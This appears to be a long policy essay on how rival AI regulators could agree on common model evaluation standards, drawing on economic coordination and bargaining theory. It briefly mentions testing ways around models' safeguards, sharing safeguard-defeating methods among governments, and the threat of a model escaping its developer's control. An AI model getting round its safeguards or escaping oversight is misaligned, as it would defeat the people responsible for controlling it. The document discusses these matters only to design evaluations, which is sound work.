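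Let a = 1 and b = 2. Acting alone, A adds tests until the cost of one more unit equals its value to A, which happens at a level of 1. B does the same, so each regulator gets 1 + 2 − 0.5 = 2.5.

If they act jointly, they count the value of each unit of testing in both countries, which is 1 + 2 = 3. They therefore raise testing to a level of 3, and each gets 3 + 6 − 4.5 = 4.5, which is 2 more than without the agreement.

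Now suppose the regulators are wrong about the spillover, and its true value is b*. The joint policy gives each regulator 3 + 3b* − 4.5, while acting alone would have given it 1 + b* − 0.5. The difference is 2b* − 2, so the joint policy leaves each regulator better off only if the true spillover is greater than 1, half of what the regulators believed.

The same rule holds for other values of a and b in this example, because the gain is always b × (b* − b/2). Regulators who share a belief can overestimate the spillover by almost a factor of two and still be better off. If there is no spillover, each loses 2 by testing more than its own public needs.

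A spillover can also be negative. Frankel (1988) argues in *Obstacles to International Macroeconomic Policy Coordination* that governments are often unsure even of the sign of their effects on each other, and that this makes it hard to claim that some coordination is better than none. In AI testing, strict rules in A's country might lead a developer to release a model in B's country first, exposing B's public to its flaws before they are fixed. With a true spillover of −0.5, the joint policy would leave each regulator worse off by 3.

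Frankel also found that the gains from coordination are usually small compared with what a country could gain by itself from understanding its own economy better. Something similar can happen with regulators. Suppose a regulator believes that its testing is worth 1 per unit to its own public, when the true value is 3. Testing at a level of 1 brings it 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, while testing at a level of 3 would bring 9 − 4.5 = 4.5. Correcting the mistake adds 2, as much as the joint policy was supposed to add, and the regulator can do it alone.

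### When the regulators disagree about the spillover

Suppose next that A believes the spillover is 4 and B believes it is 1. A might think most serious flaws appear in every version of an AI model, so a fix made for one country also protects the other. B might think developers usually fix a problem only in the market where a regulator complained.

When the regulators act alone, both still test at a level of 1, because neither counts the effect of its testing on the other. If a regulator raises its testing by d from that level, it loses d²/2 after counting the benefit to its own public. It gains the spillover multiplied by the other regulator's increase in testing.

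Say A offers to raise its testing by 3 if B raises its own by 2. A expects to gain 4 × 2 − 4.5 = 3.5, and B expects to gain 1 × 3 − 2 = 1, so both sign. If the true spillover is 0.5, A loses 3.5 and B loses 0.5. A loses more because it estimated a high spillover and so agreed to take on more of the extra work.

The problem also arises under the Nash rule that Frankel and Rockett used, so it does not come from an odd choice of terms. Under that rule, A would raise its testing by about 2.5 and B by about 1.6. If the true spillover were 0.5, A would then lose about 2.4 and B would break even.

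Several economists looked for kinds of agreement that would go wrong less often. In *International Policy Cooperation and Model Uncertainty*, Holtham and Hughes Hallett also used ten of the Brookings economic models. They found that the best policies and the gains from coordination were both quite sensitive to which model they used. Coordination was more successful when they let governments choose an economic model and their policies together.

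A simpler filter, also associated with the two economists, rejects any bargain that one side expects to harm the other. B believes the spillover is 1, so it expects A to gain 2 from B's extra testing and spend 4.5 on its own extra testing, for a net loss of 2.5. The filter therefore rules out the deal. Such a rule has a practical basis as well as a moral one, because if B is right, A will eventually notice that it is losing and may then leave the agreement or stop trusting B.

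Suppose they agree instead to raise testing by 1 each. A expects each of them to gain 3.5, and B expects each of them to gain 0.5, so the deal passes the filter. If the true spillover is 0.5, the deal breaks even.

| True spillover | A's gain if A adds 3 and B adds 2 | B's gain if A adds 3 and B adds 2 | Each regulator's gain if both add 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
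| 2 | −0.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 10 | 3.5 |

A expects to gain 3.5 either way, so by its own estimate it loses nothing by accepting the smaller deal. B expects to gain only 0.5 instead of 1, so it may need persuading. If A is right about the spillover, the smaller deal would give the two a combined gain of 7, when they could have gained 13.5.

The filter is also weak because it compares the regulators' beliefs only with each other, not with the truth. If the true spillover is 0.2, the smaller deal still passes and both regulators lose 0.3. The filter also requires each regulator to know what the other really believes. B could block a deal it didn't want by claiming to be worried about A, which is another reason for both to write down their estimates before bargaining.

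The regulators could also average their beliefs and set policy accordingly. Frankel thought this promising, because an average of two estimates is often more accurate than either. But he noted that one party might expect to be worse off under it than with no agreement. Here, the average of 4 and 1 is 2.5, so each regulator would raise its testing by 2.5. A would expect to gain about 6.9, but B would expect to lose about 0.6, so B would refuse unless A gave way on some other threat that B cares about more.

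Frankel and Rockett suggested that if averaging proved better, ministers at international meetings might do well to spend more time debating how the world works and less debating which policies they want from one another. For A and B, this would mean checking whether developers fixed a sample of past flaws in both countries. The answer might bring the figures of 4 and 1 closer together, and it would be useful even if A and B never signed an agreement.

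### Uncertainty and learning

In the example so far, each regulator is certain of its own figure for the spillover. Real regulators are more likely to think several values are possible. Suppose both consider 4 and 0 equally likely, and they agree to raise testing by 2 each. They will gain 6 or lose 2, so on average they gain 2, as they would if they knew the spillover was 2. Uncertainty is therefore no reason to stay out of an agreement, provided that the regulators' average estimate is about right and they can bear the possible loss.

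In their working paper, Frankel and Rockett considered adding this kind of uncertainty but saw no evident reason why it would change their conclusion. The economists Atish Ghosh and Paul Masson disagreed and treated uncertainty and learning as reasons to coordinate. Three decades later, Hefeker and Neugart returned to the still-open question in *Policy Coordination under Model Disagreement and Uncertainty* (2019).

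Learning can turn a bad deal into a good one if the regulators are free to leave. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that the spillover is 4 and an 80% chance that it is 0, and they again consider raising testing by 2 each. Each can expect to lose 0.4 a year, since 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.4. Over a five-year commitment, each would lose 2 on average, so they should refuse it.

But suppose the first year reveals the true spillover, and the regulators can stop if it is 0. They still expect to lose 0.4 in the first year. In each of the next four years, they have a 20% chance of gaining 6 and otherwise lose nothing, for an expected gain of 1.2 a year. The expected total is now 4.8 − 0.4 = 4.4. The increase comes from the right to stop, since the tests and beliefs are the same as before.

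This depends on the first year being informative, and the regulators may learn very little from it about rare disasters. If joint testing cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%, a year without one would be only about 1% more likely with the testing than without it (0.99 compared with 0.98). The regulators would learn faster from more frequent events. They could count how many flaws found by one regulator also existed in the version used in the other's country, and how many of those the developer then fixed in both.

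### How testing differs from monetary policy

The economists' results are probably too gloomy for AI evaluations in some respects. A money supply has its effects through prices, wages and trade, which many other things also affect, so it can take years to see whether a coordinated expansion helped. People can examine a test result directly. If AISI finds a way around an AI model's safeguards, testers elsewhere can try the same method on the version sold in their own country, then again after the developer announces a repair.

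Frankel treated exchanging information as a reason for governments to cooperate, separate from any agreement to change their policies. Regulators can likewise share test results without promising to do more testing. The results may be worth having even if the two sides interpret them differently, though their value then depends on what each side has agreed to do about them.

Joint testing can also save money, a benefit with no counterpart in the monetary calculations. One evaluator can sometimes run a test that two governments need, whereas one central bank cannot set the money supply for both countries. Suppose the joint policy in the original example also saves each regulator 1.5 by ending duplicated work. Its gain becomes 2b* − 0.5, so the agreement leaves the regulators better off if the true spillover is greater than 0.25, compared with 1 without the saving.

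Some of that saving may be false, since a common test may miss a threat that only one of the separate tests covered. A developer can also prepare more easily for one test than for two different ones. If these losses are worth 1 to each regulator, the net saving is only 0.5, and the true spillover has to be greater than 0.75. These losses matter most when the regulators disagree about the threat, because their separate tests are then least likely to be duplicates.

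Regulators can also usually undo a testing agreement. A regulator that finds a common test useless can stop running it before the next AI model arrives, having lost only some staff time. Stopping is harder once the test is written into a law or contract, or once developers have planned their release schedules around it. Even if regulators drop a bad test, they cannot recover the months that a useful medical product spent waiting, or recall an open-weight AI model released because of a misleading result.

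The spillover is also more likely to be positive than it was in the monetary case, where rival economic models disagreed about whether an American expansion would have a positive or negative effect on Europe. There are fewer obvious ways that finding and fixing a dangerous flaw in one country could make another less safe, although a developer might move its first release to the other country. The bigger danger is probably that regulators expect a large benefit abroad and get a small one.

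### When a joint standard pays

These considerations fit into one condition. Let d_A and d_B be the extra testing that each regulator agrees to do, k the duplicated cost that A saves, and c what A loses in coverage and in the expense of running the agreement. A is better off if:

b*·d_B + k − d_A²/2 − c > 0

B's condition is the same, but with d_A and d_B exchanged and with B's own values of k and c. An agreement leaves both regulators better off only if both conditions hold for the true spillover. Neither regulator knows that spillover, but they can arrange the agreement so that both conditions are likely to hold.

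It is safest to base the amount of extra testing on the lower of the two spillover estimates. If both regulators add the amount that the sceptic would choose for both, the deal leaves them better off whenever the true spillover is more than half the sceptic's estimate, even without counting any savings. A worried regulator that wants more testing than this can do it at its own expense, for the sake of its own public, but it shouldn't count on benefits from the other regulator's testing to offset that expense.

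The spillover is likely to be high when a developer sells the same version of an AI model everywhere and applies repairs to every copy at once. It is also high for threats that cross borders, because a person in B's country can use an AI model to attack a hospital in A's. It will be lower if the developer keeps separate versions for each market, or if the harm depends on a local language or local law. Two regulators can therefore decide risk by risk, and may find a joint standard worthwhile for hacking but not for bias in hiring.

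If the regulators still disagree about the spillover, each should check whether it expects the other to gain from the joint standard. If either doesn't, they can reduce the extra testing until it does. They should also set a date for reviewing the agreement and choose in advance something they can measure by then, such as the number of shared flaws that developers repaired, to help each side judge whether to use its right to leave.

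Even a deal that benefits both regulators needs a way to check that both comply. In the original example, each regulator gets 4.5 when both test at a level of 3. If A quietly cuts back to 1 while B stays at 3, A gets 6.5 and B gets only 0.5. Both face this temptation however closely they agree about the threat, so each will want to see evidence of the other's tests.

Sometimes no amount of extra testing would leave both regulators better off. If B is convinced that the spillover is zero, it will see any extra testing of its own as a burden with no benefit. A joint test can then benefit B only by saving it work, and it saves none if the regulators' threat models are so different that neither would have run the other's test. Such regulators would do better to keep their separate tests and exchange the results, which takes little effort and may eventually show which of them was right about the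 spillover.

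## Choosing which parts of an evaluation to make common

Two regulators can choose what goes into a common standard without first settling their dispute about threats, because many parts of a test work the same way whoever the attacker is.

Regulators can standardize terms and reporting with the least agreement about threats. Regulator A, which fears an amateur, and Regulator B, which fears a trained team, can both require evaluators to name the version of the AI model they tested, record whether its safeguards were on, and state how many attempts they counted. Each can use that information for its own purposes.

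Regulators need more agreement on the test procedure, but only on parts of it. An evaluator who adjusts prompts on the same questions that produce the final score will probably get a score that is too high, so A and B both have reason to forbid this. Agreeing on a time limit or a list of permitted software will be harder, because those settings depend on how patient, rich and skilled the attacker is.

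Regulators need to agree fully on their assumptions about the threat only if they want a single threat model, and they can publish two instead. They may also want the same threshold for different reasons. Suppose regulator A wants a safety review of any AI model that answers 60% of a set of virology questions correctly, because it thinks an amateur could then follow a laboratory protocol. Regulator B also wants a review at 60%, because it thinks the AI model could then save a trained team several weeks. They can write 60% into the standard and leave out their reasons.

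### Agreeing on a practice but not on the reasons

In a 1995 article, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement. He argued that judges with opposing philosophies can still decide cases together by accepting a result or a modest rule without sharing a theory behind it. Two people can support protecting an endangered plant, one because she values nature for its own sake and the other because he hopes the plant will yield a medicine. Sunstein also described the opposite, in which people share a general principle, such as equality, but disagree about what it requires in a particular case.

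Regulators can save a lot of time this way, and none has to concede that its threat model was wrong. The agreement may also survive if one of them later changes its mind about the threat.

The weakness appears in cases the regulators did not foresee. Suppose an AI model scores 65% on the virology questions with its safeguards off, but the developer shows that the safeguards block nearly all such questions. A sees no need for a review because it thinks an amateur can't get past the safeguards, but B wants one because it thinks a trained team can. They can't settle this by appealing to the purpose of the 60% rule, because they never agreed on one. If they had recorded their separate reasons next to the rule, they could at least have predicted that they would disagree about safeguards.

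### What the Network agreed and left open in February 2026

The Network's members discussed good testing practice in San Diego in 2025, and AISI published their points of consensus the following February. They agreed that evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before developing or running it, and that this objective should determine whether they test an AI model's best performance or its performance in expected everyday use. Evaluators should also describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check transcripts for errors, report each evaluation separately, estimate uncertainty, consider different languages and cultures, and write headline findings that non-specialists can follow. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* presents the list more narrowly, as practices for automated evaluations.

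Most of these points fit Sunstein's opposite case, in which parties agree on a principle but leave the particulars open. For example, ten governments can easily agree that a test needs a clear objective if none of them has to say what that objective is.

The members left five questions open: whether evaluations should use risk models, what evaluators with limited resources should do first, what information they should share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system (a model and the software and tools around it). The argument for risk models, which are similar to threat models, is that they tie a test to a concrete scenario when it might otherwise measure an abstract ability. But participants pointed out that some evaluations, such as public benchmarks, do not try to measure risk.

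That objection is fair for a benchmark that helps businesses choose a product. It is less convincing for a regulator deciding whether to restrict a product, because a score alone gives no reason to act. El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that risk assessment defines what is acceptable and evaluation checks whether failures occur, so evaluation without risk framing loses its normative grounding.

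Several members later wrote about the open questions. Singapore's institute covered testing whole systems, and Canada's innovation department, ISED, covered disclosure in *What information should AI evaluators share?* France's institute, INESIA, covered priorities. According to AISI, INESIA recommends that evaluators first work out which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. This comes close to requiring a risk model, since a regulator can hardly say which result would change its decision without some idea of how harm would come about. None of the three posts that AISI lists is about risk models as such, though ISED directs readers to a post by the EU AI Office's safety unit on which risks to test for.

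### The best practice document of July 2026

The Network (NAAIMES) went into much more detail in its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026). *Best Practice* covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. It is for outside evaluators who use existing tests, including those who work for governments and businesses.

The document leaves out tests of safeguards, AI agents, and how an AI model tends to behave. It also leaves out expert assessments, the interpretation of results, and human uplift studies, which measure how much an AI model helps people. Regulator A would run uplift studies with amateurs and Regulator B would run them with specialists, so the Network has not standardised the test that either regulator cares about most.

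Within its scope, the guidance is fairly exact about method and leaves most choices that depend on the attacker to the evaluator.

| Part of the test | What the Network recommends | What the evaluator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | State it before the test and in the report | Which purpose |
| Questions | Document what each benchmark measures and check its quality | Which benchmarks |
| Scoring | Use the same criteria and graders for every AI model compared, and check automated graders against people | The criteria and the summary statistic |
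| Prompts | Tune them on separate questions and record every change | The wording, and whether every AI model gets the same prompt |
| Attempts | Run several trials and document how they count | How many |
| Safeguards | Record whether they are on or off, and justify the choice | On or off |
| Records | Keep full logs, with the AI model's version, provider and settings | Which software to use |

NAAIMES gives specific advice on prompts. It suggests trying ideas on two to five questions, tuning prompts on 70–80% of the questions, and keeping the remaining 20–30% for the final score. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions written by specialists, so this split would leave about 80 for scoring. A score of 50% on 80 questions has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, so it would not clearly fall below a threshold of 60%. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb,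 though, and says that a large set of questions needs a smaller share for tuning.

The Network mentions threat models in its advice on choosing benchmarks. If a benchmark is related to the evaluator's objective but does not measure it directly, the evaluator should use threat models, along with use cases and expert knowledge, to show the connection. Threat models are thus one kind of evidence among several, and the Network does not require anyone to have one.

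The Network built on NIST AI 800-2, an American set of draft practices for automated benchmark tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US centre took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. The Network drew on it for the design principles that results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and costs should be manageable. It repeatedly refers readers to the NIST text for detail, and describes its own contribution as more specific advice for outside evaluators, especially on capability elicitation.

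This probably made agreement easier, but it also ties the Network's guidance to one member's document. The guidance links to the initial public draft, so other members will need to check whether NIST's later changes suit them.

As El Filali and Bedar point out, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" but does little to define these. The Network's guidance could help define them for automated tests, although it is voluntary and doesn't cover which risks to test for.

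### Declaring an attacker

Zhang argues that regulators who can't agree on a threat model can still require every evaluator to declare one, because the declarations are meant to reveal disagreements. Without them, two laboratories may seem to measure the same risk when they have different attackers in mind.

Zhang describes an attacker by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each attribute has four or five levels. Organisation, for example, runs from a lone individual or tiny cluster to an institution of a hundred people or more, and money from under $1,000 to over $10 million. The levels draw on research into terrorism and cybercrime, including a study of the cost of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe.

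Zhang surveyed how developers describe attackers in their safety policies, covering the twelve developers that had published one by April 2026. For hacking, the start-up Magic described someone with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million to spend on computing. Microsoft referred to a "low-skilled actor", and Google DeepMind to "well-resourced state actors". For chemical, biological and similar weapons, Amazon named "a non-subject matter expert", while Microsoft's descriptions included experts with a PhD. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for either kind of threat. Evaluators could design a test around Magic's attacker, but they would have to guess what Microsoft's "low-skilled actor" can do.

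A hypothetical hacking test shows how much the choice of declared attacker can matter. The AI model has to break into a copy of a company's network, and each attempt takes four hours and costs $50. Regulator A declares the attacker to be a lone amateur, and Regulator B declares a criminal group similar to one of Zhang's examples.

| | Regulator A's attacker | Regulator B's attacker |
|---|---|---|
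| Skill with AI | Types prompts into a chatbot | Builds software around the AI model |
| Knowledge of hacking | Basic concepts | Basic concepts |
| Organisation | One person | Five people with an informal leader |
| Equipment | Home computer | Its own servers |
| Money | $500 | $100,000 |
| Time | 20 hours | One week |
| **Tools in the test** | Chat window only | Hacking software, ten attempts at once |
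| **Time limit** | 20 hours | 168 hours |
| **Number of attempts** | 5 | 420 |

Regulator A's attacker, an amateur, can afford ten attempts but has time for only five. Regulator B's attacker, a group, has time for 420 attempts, which cost $21,000. Suppose the AI model succeeds in 1% of attempts, and that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%, for the amateur and 1 − 0.99⁴²⁰, or about 98.5%, for the group. The gap might be wider in practice, since the group also has better tools.

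If both regulators restrict release when the chance of a break-in reaches 50%, A acts once the AI model succeeds in about 13% of single attempts, and B acts at about 0.17%. They agree about any AI model below 0.17% or above 13%, so they could work together for years without noticing a problem, until an AI model falls between those figures and the dispute returns.

A declaration explains the two verdicts but may not let B reuse A's test. If the success rate is 1%, five attempts will usually all fail, and B can learn almost nothing from them about what would happen in 420 attempts. An evaluator needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Those would cost $15,000, compared with $250 for A's five. B could offer to pay for the extra attempts if A reports every result separately, and each regulator could then apply its own limit to the same data. The regulators would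 still need separate runs for their different tools.

Evaluators can also adjust the help they give the AI model during the test. Zhang suggests giving hints for steps that the declared attacker could complete unaided, so that the model doesn't fail at a step where the attacker wouldn't need its help. If the declared attacker is skilled, evaluators should do more to elicit the model's capabilities, including training it further.

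Zhang's examples suggest that people will not always apply the six attributes consistently. Zhang describes a radicalised graduate researcher as having little experience with AI beyond ordinary chatbots, but places the researcher at the second level of skill, which involves running one's own AI model. Zhang also places the criminal group at a level defined by owning and controlling equipment, although the group rents its equipment. Evaluators should therefore publish a written description alongside the levels. It would also be worth having two teams classify the same attacker separately before regulators depend on the scheme.

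The scheme doesn't cover threats without a human attacker. Regulators who worry about an AI model escaping its developer's control would have to declare other things, such as which systems the model can reach, how long it runs unsupervised, and who can shut it down.

### What rivals can share

Some of the information that would make tests comparable is dangerous or strategically valuable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways cooperation could backfire. It could advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose national secrets, or let someone do damage, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

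They judged that rivals could more easily cooperate on written protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI systems than on evaluations or shared infrastructure. A protocol mostly records what all sides already know, but a test of whether an AI model could attack a country's power grid may reveal how the grid works. A good measure of a dangerous ability also helps anyone trying to build it.

Sharing elicitation methods is especially sensitive because a method that helps a regulator find an AI model's limits may also help a rival's developers improve their product. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks and later became part of the standing instructions of some commercial models. The UK's AI Security Institute, however, wants common tools and shared norms for elicitation across the research community.

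Regulators can partly reconcile these aims by sharing the rules of elicitation but not the prompts. The Network's July document does roughly this when it explains how to divide the questions and record changes. ISED goes further by varying what each audience receives. The public would get a general description of a sensitive test, trusted governments could get methods for defeating safeguards, and the developer would get the detailed findings it needs to fix those safeguards. But the trusted governments ISED has in mind are those like the Network's members, which do not include China.

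If a rival keeps its prompts secret, other regulators can't easily tell whether a low score reflects a weak AI model or weak elicitation. They could check the rival's elicitation by having both sides test the same AI model on a harmless task, such as ordinary programming, and comparing scores. Bucknall and colleagues think work on non-sensitive abilities may avoid the risk of helping a rival. A good result on programming would not prove that the rival also tests biology well, but a bad one would be a reason to doubt its biology tests.

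Rivals have shared limited information before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others photograph their territory from the air, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. Regulators could similarly agree on how much detail a test report gives, for example by having it include the number of attempts and a range for the score.

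Bucknall and colleagues based their ranking on their own assessment of the risks and did not compare the benefits. They suggest that rivals could test together for false or biased content without exposing secrets. But the United States and China disagree sharply about which political claims are false, so they may never accept the same correct answers for such a test, even if it is safe to share.

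### A minimum core or one full standard

A minimum core would contain the reporting rules, the scoring and record-keeping practices, and perhaps a few shared tests. Each regulator would add tests for the threats that concern it. A full standard would also specify the assumed attacker, the tools, the number of attempts and the passing threshold, so that a single pass or fail result would apply to all regulators.

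The full standard takes the least staff time. Suppose a test takes ten weeks, six of them spent on getting access, preparing the AI model and keeping records. Two separate tests take 20 weeks. A common core of those six weeks, with a four-week addition for each regulator, takes 6 + 4 + 4 = 14. A full standard takes ten, but it saves the last four weeks by omitting the second regulator's tests for the attacker in its own threat model.

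If each regulator rejects the tests it finds irrelevant or too sensitive, the core may contain only tests nobody objects to, such as multiple-choice questions about published biology. Neither A nor B would learn much from these about the attacker it fears. NAAIMES warns of a related problem, which is that evaluators who automate their grading tend to favour whatever a machine can score easily. Ministers may then treat a pass on the common test as evidence of safety, even though neither regulator does.

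To guard against this, regulators could include a test in the core only if at least one of them can name a result that would change its decision. They could also leave pass marks out of the core, so that nobody can present the core as a safety certificate.

A full standard can build in one side's threat model without anyone mentioning it. Suppose the standard for the hacking test allows five attempts over 20 hours, through a chat window. Together these settings describe A's amateur, though they look like ordinary technical details. If B accepts them, it will approve an AI model that would almost certainly succeed for the criminal group. Before signing, B should ask of each setting which attacker would have to stop there.

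Many threats also lack a widely accepted risk model that a full standard could use. The Alignment Forum post *a call for better risk modelling* argues that many essential risks have no solid standard model, that most existing models are open to serious criticism, and that AI is far behind aviation and nuclear engineering in risk modelling. If regulators chose a model now, they might find it hard to replace after developers had built their procedures around it.

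A shared core with declared attackers and national additions therefore seems better than a full standard for most threats at present. A full standard could still work where one attacker can do everything the other can. In the hacking test, any AI model that could break in for A's amateur could also break in for B's group. A standard based on the group would therefore flag every model A worries about, though A would have to accept alarms about models it considers safe. In biology, this solution fails if the test measures how much an AI model adds to what people already know, because A could learn little about amateurs from a low result with B's specialists.

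## Bargaining over the standard

Even when one test could serve two regulators, they have to decide whose to use. Each has trained staff and bought software for its own version, and developers in its country have arranged their records to suit it. Each would therefore prefer a common test that requires the other regulator to make most of the changes.

The table gives invented yearly payoffs for regulators A and B.

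| | B uses B's test | B uses A's test |
|---|---|---|
| A uses A's test | Each gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 2 |
| A uses B's test | A gets 2, B gets 4 | Each gets 0 |

Both regulators do better with either common test than with two separate ones. Once both use A's test, B has a payoff of 2 and would get only 1 by going back to its own test, so it stays, although it would have preferred the 4 it gets when both use B's test. The arrangement therefore needs little enforcement, unlike a regulator's promise to do more testing than is in its interest. The hard part is choosing between the two tests, and more research won't help, because neither regulator has misunderstood anything.

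Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, found this kind of conflict in international disputes over broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and remote sensing. The states disagreed about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Krasner attributes the results to the states' interests and relative power, and notes that in some areas they never created an international regime.

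### Who adapts

A regulator that can manage alone has an advantage. Suppose A has so many testers that separate tests are worth 3 to it instead of 1. It would then rather work alone than adopt B's test, which is worth 2 to it. B therefore has to choose between A's test, worth 2 to B, and no common test, worth 1. If separate tests are worth 3 to both regulators, there will probably be no common test. A payment from one to the other couldn't change this, because together they get 6 with or without a common test.

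A regulator with a larger market can more easily require its own test. Suppose regulators A and B each demand a special test that costs a developer 5 million. The developer takes A's test because it expects to earn 100 million in A's country, but it stays out of B's country, where it expects to earn only 4 million, and B's public loses the product. B may do better to accept A's report. The European Commission has this kind of influence because it can restrict access to a large market. The US government has a different kind because many leading developers are American and already give its testing centre AI models with reduced safeguards.

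A regulator can also gain by moving first. If A publishes its test, and developers build their procedures around it before B has written one, B again has to choose between 2 and 1. An announcement alone isn't enough, because B can ignore it if A can still switch easily. The Network's guidance of July 2026 built on a draft that NIST had already written, which shows the advantage of having a text ready.

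Regulators can also divide the choices between them. If they use A's test for hacking and B's for biology, and the two areas matter equally, each gets an average of 3. If they use A's test for everything, A could give B staff or computing time worth 1, which would produce the same result.

### Why a longer agreement can be harder to reach

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides cooperation between states into two phases. States first bargain over the terms of an agreement and then have to keep to them. The second phase is a repeated prisoners' dilemma, in which each side gains in any one round by cheating but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. Earlier theorists had argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a cheat has more to lose. Fearon accepts this for the second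 phase but shows that the same expectation can make states bargain harder in the first, because whoever wins better terms will enjoy them for longer.

The payoffs in the table illustrate this. Suppose B can accept A's test now and get 2 a year, or hold out for a year and get 1 for that year. B thinks there is a 10% chance that A will give in during that year, and will accept A's test if A does not. If the agreement would expire T years from now, accepting at once gives B a total of 2T. Holding out gives B 1 in the first year and an expected 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2 in each later year, for a total of 1 + 2.2 × (T − 1). Holding out is better if T is more than 6, so B would accept a three-year agreement at once but hold out over a twenty-year one. If A reasons the same way, both may lose several years of agreement.

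A very short agreement is hard to enforce, though. In the earlier example of joint testing, a regulator that quietly cut back gained 2 in the first year, but it would lose 2 in every later year if the other then stopped cooperating. It would therefore gain overall by cheating in a one-year agreement, but not by cheating in the first year of a three-year one.

Regulators can partly avoid this conflict by making membership open-ended and reviewing the terms every few years. B can then accept A's test without permanently giving up its own. This works less well if B expects A to be much stronger by the time of the review. In research on war, Tingley found that when an actor expects to lose bargaining strength, valuing the future more gives it more reason to choose a wasteful conflict. B might similarly refuse to make a small concession today because it doesn't trust A to be generous later.

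### When both sides expect to win

Regulators can be slow to settle when they disagree about who will win the argument. Suppose regulators A and B can share a gain of 10 by settling now. If they don't settle, each will spend 1 on making its case to an international committee, which will choose one of their tests, and the winner will get the full 10. A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, and B thinks it has a 70% chance. A expects 8 − 1 = 7 from the committee, and B expects 7 − 1 = 6. Those expectations add up to 13, so no split of 10 can satisfy both, and they go to the committee.

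Economists have used this reasoning to explain why people go to court, as Yildiz (2010) describes in *Bargaining with Optimism*. A plaintiff and a defendant who do not mind risk will fail to settle if:

p₁ − p₂ > (c₁ + c₂) / J

Here p₁ and p₂ are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, c₁ and c₂ are their legal costs, and J is the sum at stake. In the regulators' case, A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts it at 0.3. The gap of 0.5 is larger than (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2.

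A committee that could blend the two tests might make a settlement easier. Andreoni and Madoff, whose work Yildiz reviews, found that optimism does more damage under winner-take-all rules than when a judge can choose an amount in between. Suppose A expects to get 60% of the gain from the committee's blend, and B expects to get 55%. A now expects 6 − 1 = 5 and B expects 5.5 − 1 = 4.5. These add up to 9.5, which is less than the total gain of 10, so they can settle.

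Negotiators who stay optimistic may agree surprisingly quickly when no committee or court will decide for them. *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (Yildiz, 2003) analyses two players who divide a dollar that loses value with each round of talks. In each round, one player, chosen at random, makes an offer, and the other accepts or refuses it. The players disagree about who is likely to make the later offers, and each knows what the other believes.

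Suppose first that the dollar is worth 1 today, 0.70 tomorrow and nothing after that. Each player is certain that it will make tomorrow's offer and that the other will then have to accept anything. Each therefore wants at least 0.70 today, and because they can't both have that, they wait.

Suppose there are four dates and the dollar keeps 70% of its value from one date to the next. Each player is always certain that it will make all the remaining offers. The table gives the shares as fractions of the dollar's remaining value at each date.

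| Date | What each expects from refusing | Total for both | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (last) | 0 | 0 | The player making the offer takes everything |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.40 | No agreement |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.98 | Agreement, with 0.51 for the player making the offer |
| 0 (today) | 0.36 | 0.71 | Agreement at once |

The players would not agree at date 2, so a player who refuses an offer at date 1 must wait two rounds, which reduces the value of refusing to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The player making the offer at date 1 therefore has to give the other 0.49 and keeps 0.51. Today, each player is certain that it will make that offer, but 0.51 at date 1 is worth only 0.7 × 0.51 ≈ 0.36 now. Both can get more than that today, so they agree.

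Yildiz proves a more general result. Let S be the sum of the shares the two players expect at a given date, y their optimism (the amount by which their chances of making the offer add up to more than 1), and δ the part of the value that survives each round. Where they would agree:

S today = 1 + y × (1 − δ × S tomorrow)

The more the players expect from later rounds, the less anyone can gain by making the current offer. If both know that they will stay optimistic for long enough, they agree immediately. Two regulators who both know that neither will ever change its mind may therefore have little reason to delay agreement.

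The result has several limits that matter for regulators. A deadline, such as a summit, can make both sides wait until just before it, and Yildiz reports that they may lose about half of the gain. A regulator that expects to do well by testing alone may also wait, however stubborn the other is. If the regulators can't see each other's beliefs, each has a reason to seem more confident than it is. Ali (2006) notes that the theorem covers only two parties, and finds that optimism can cause delay when more bargain, as they would in a network with ten members. The delay becomes very short, though, if they can make offers in quick succession.

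### Waiting for evidence to persuade the other side

The players in the previous example never learn. Yildiz (2004) let them learn as they bargained and found a new reason for delay. A player who believes it is in a strong position expects future evidence to show this, so it waits for the other side to see the evidence and give way. The other side does the same. Learning slows over time, and they settle once the remaining evidence is no longer worth waiting for. By then they may have lost about 17% of the gain, as both knew from the start they would.

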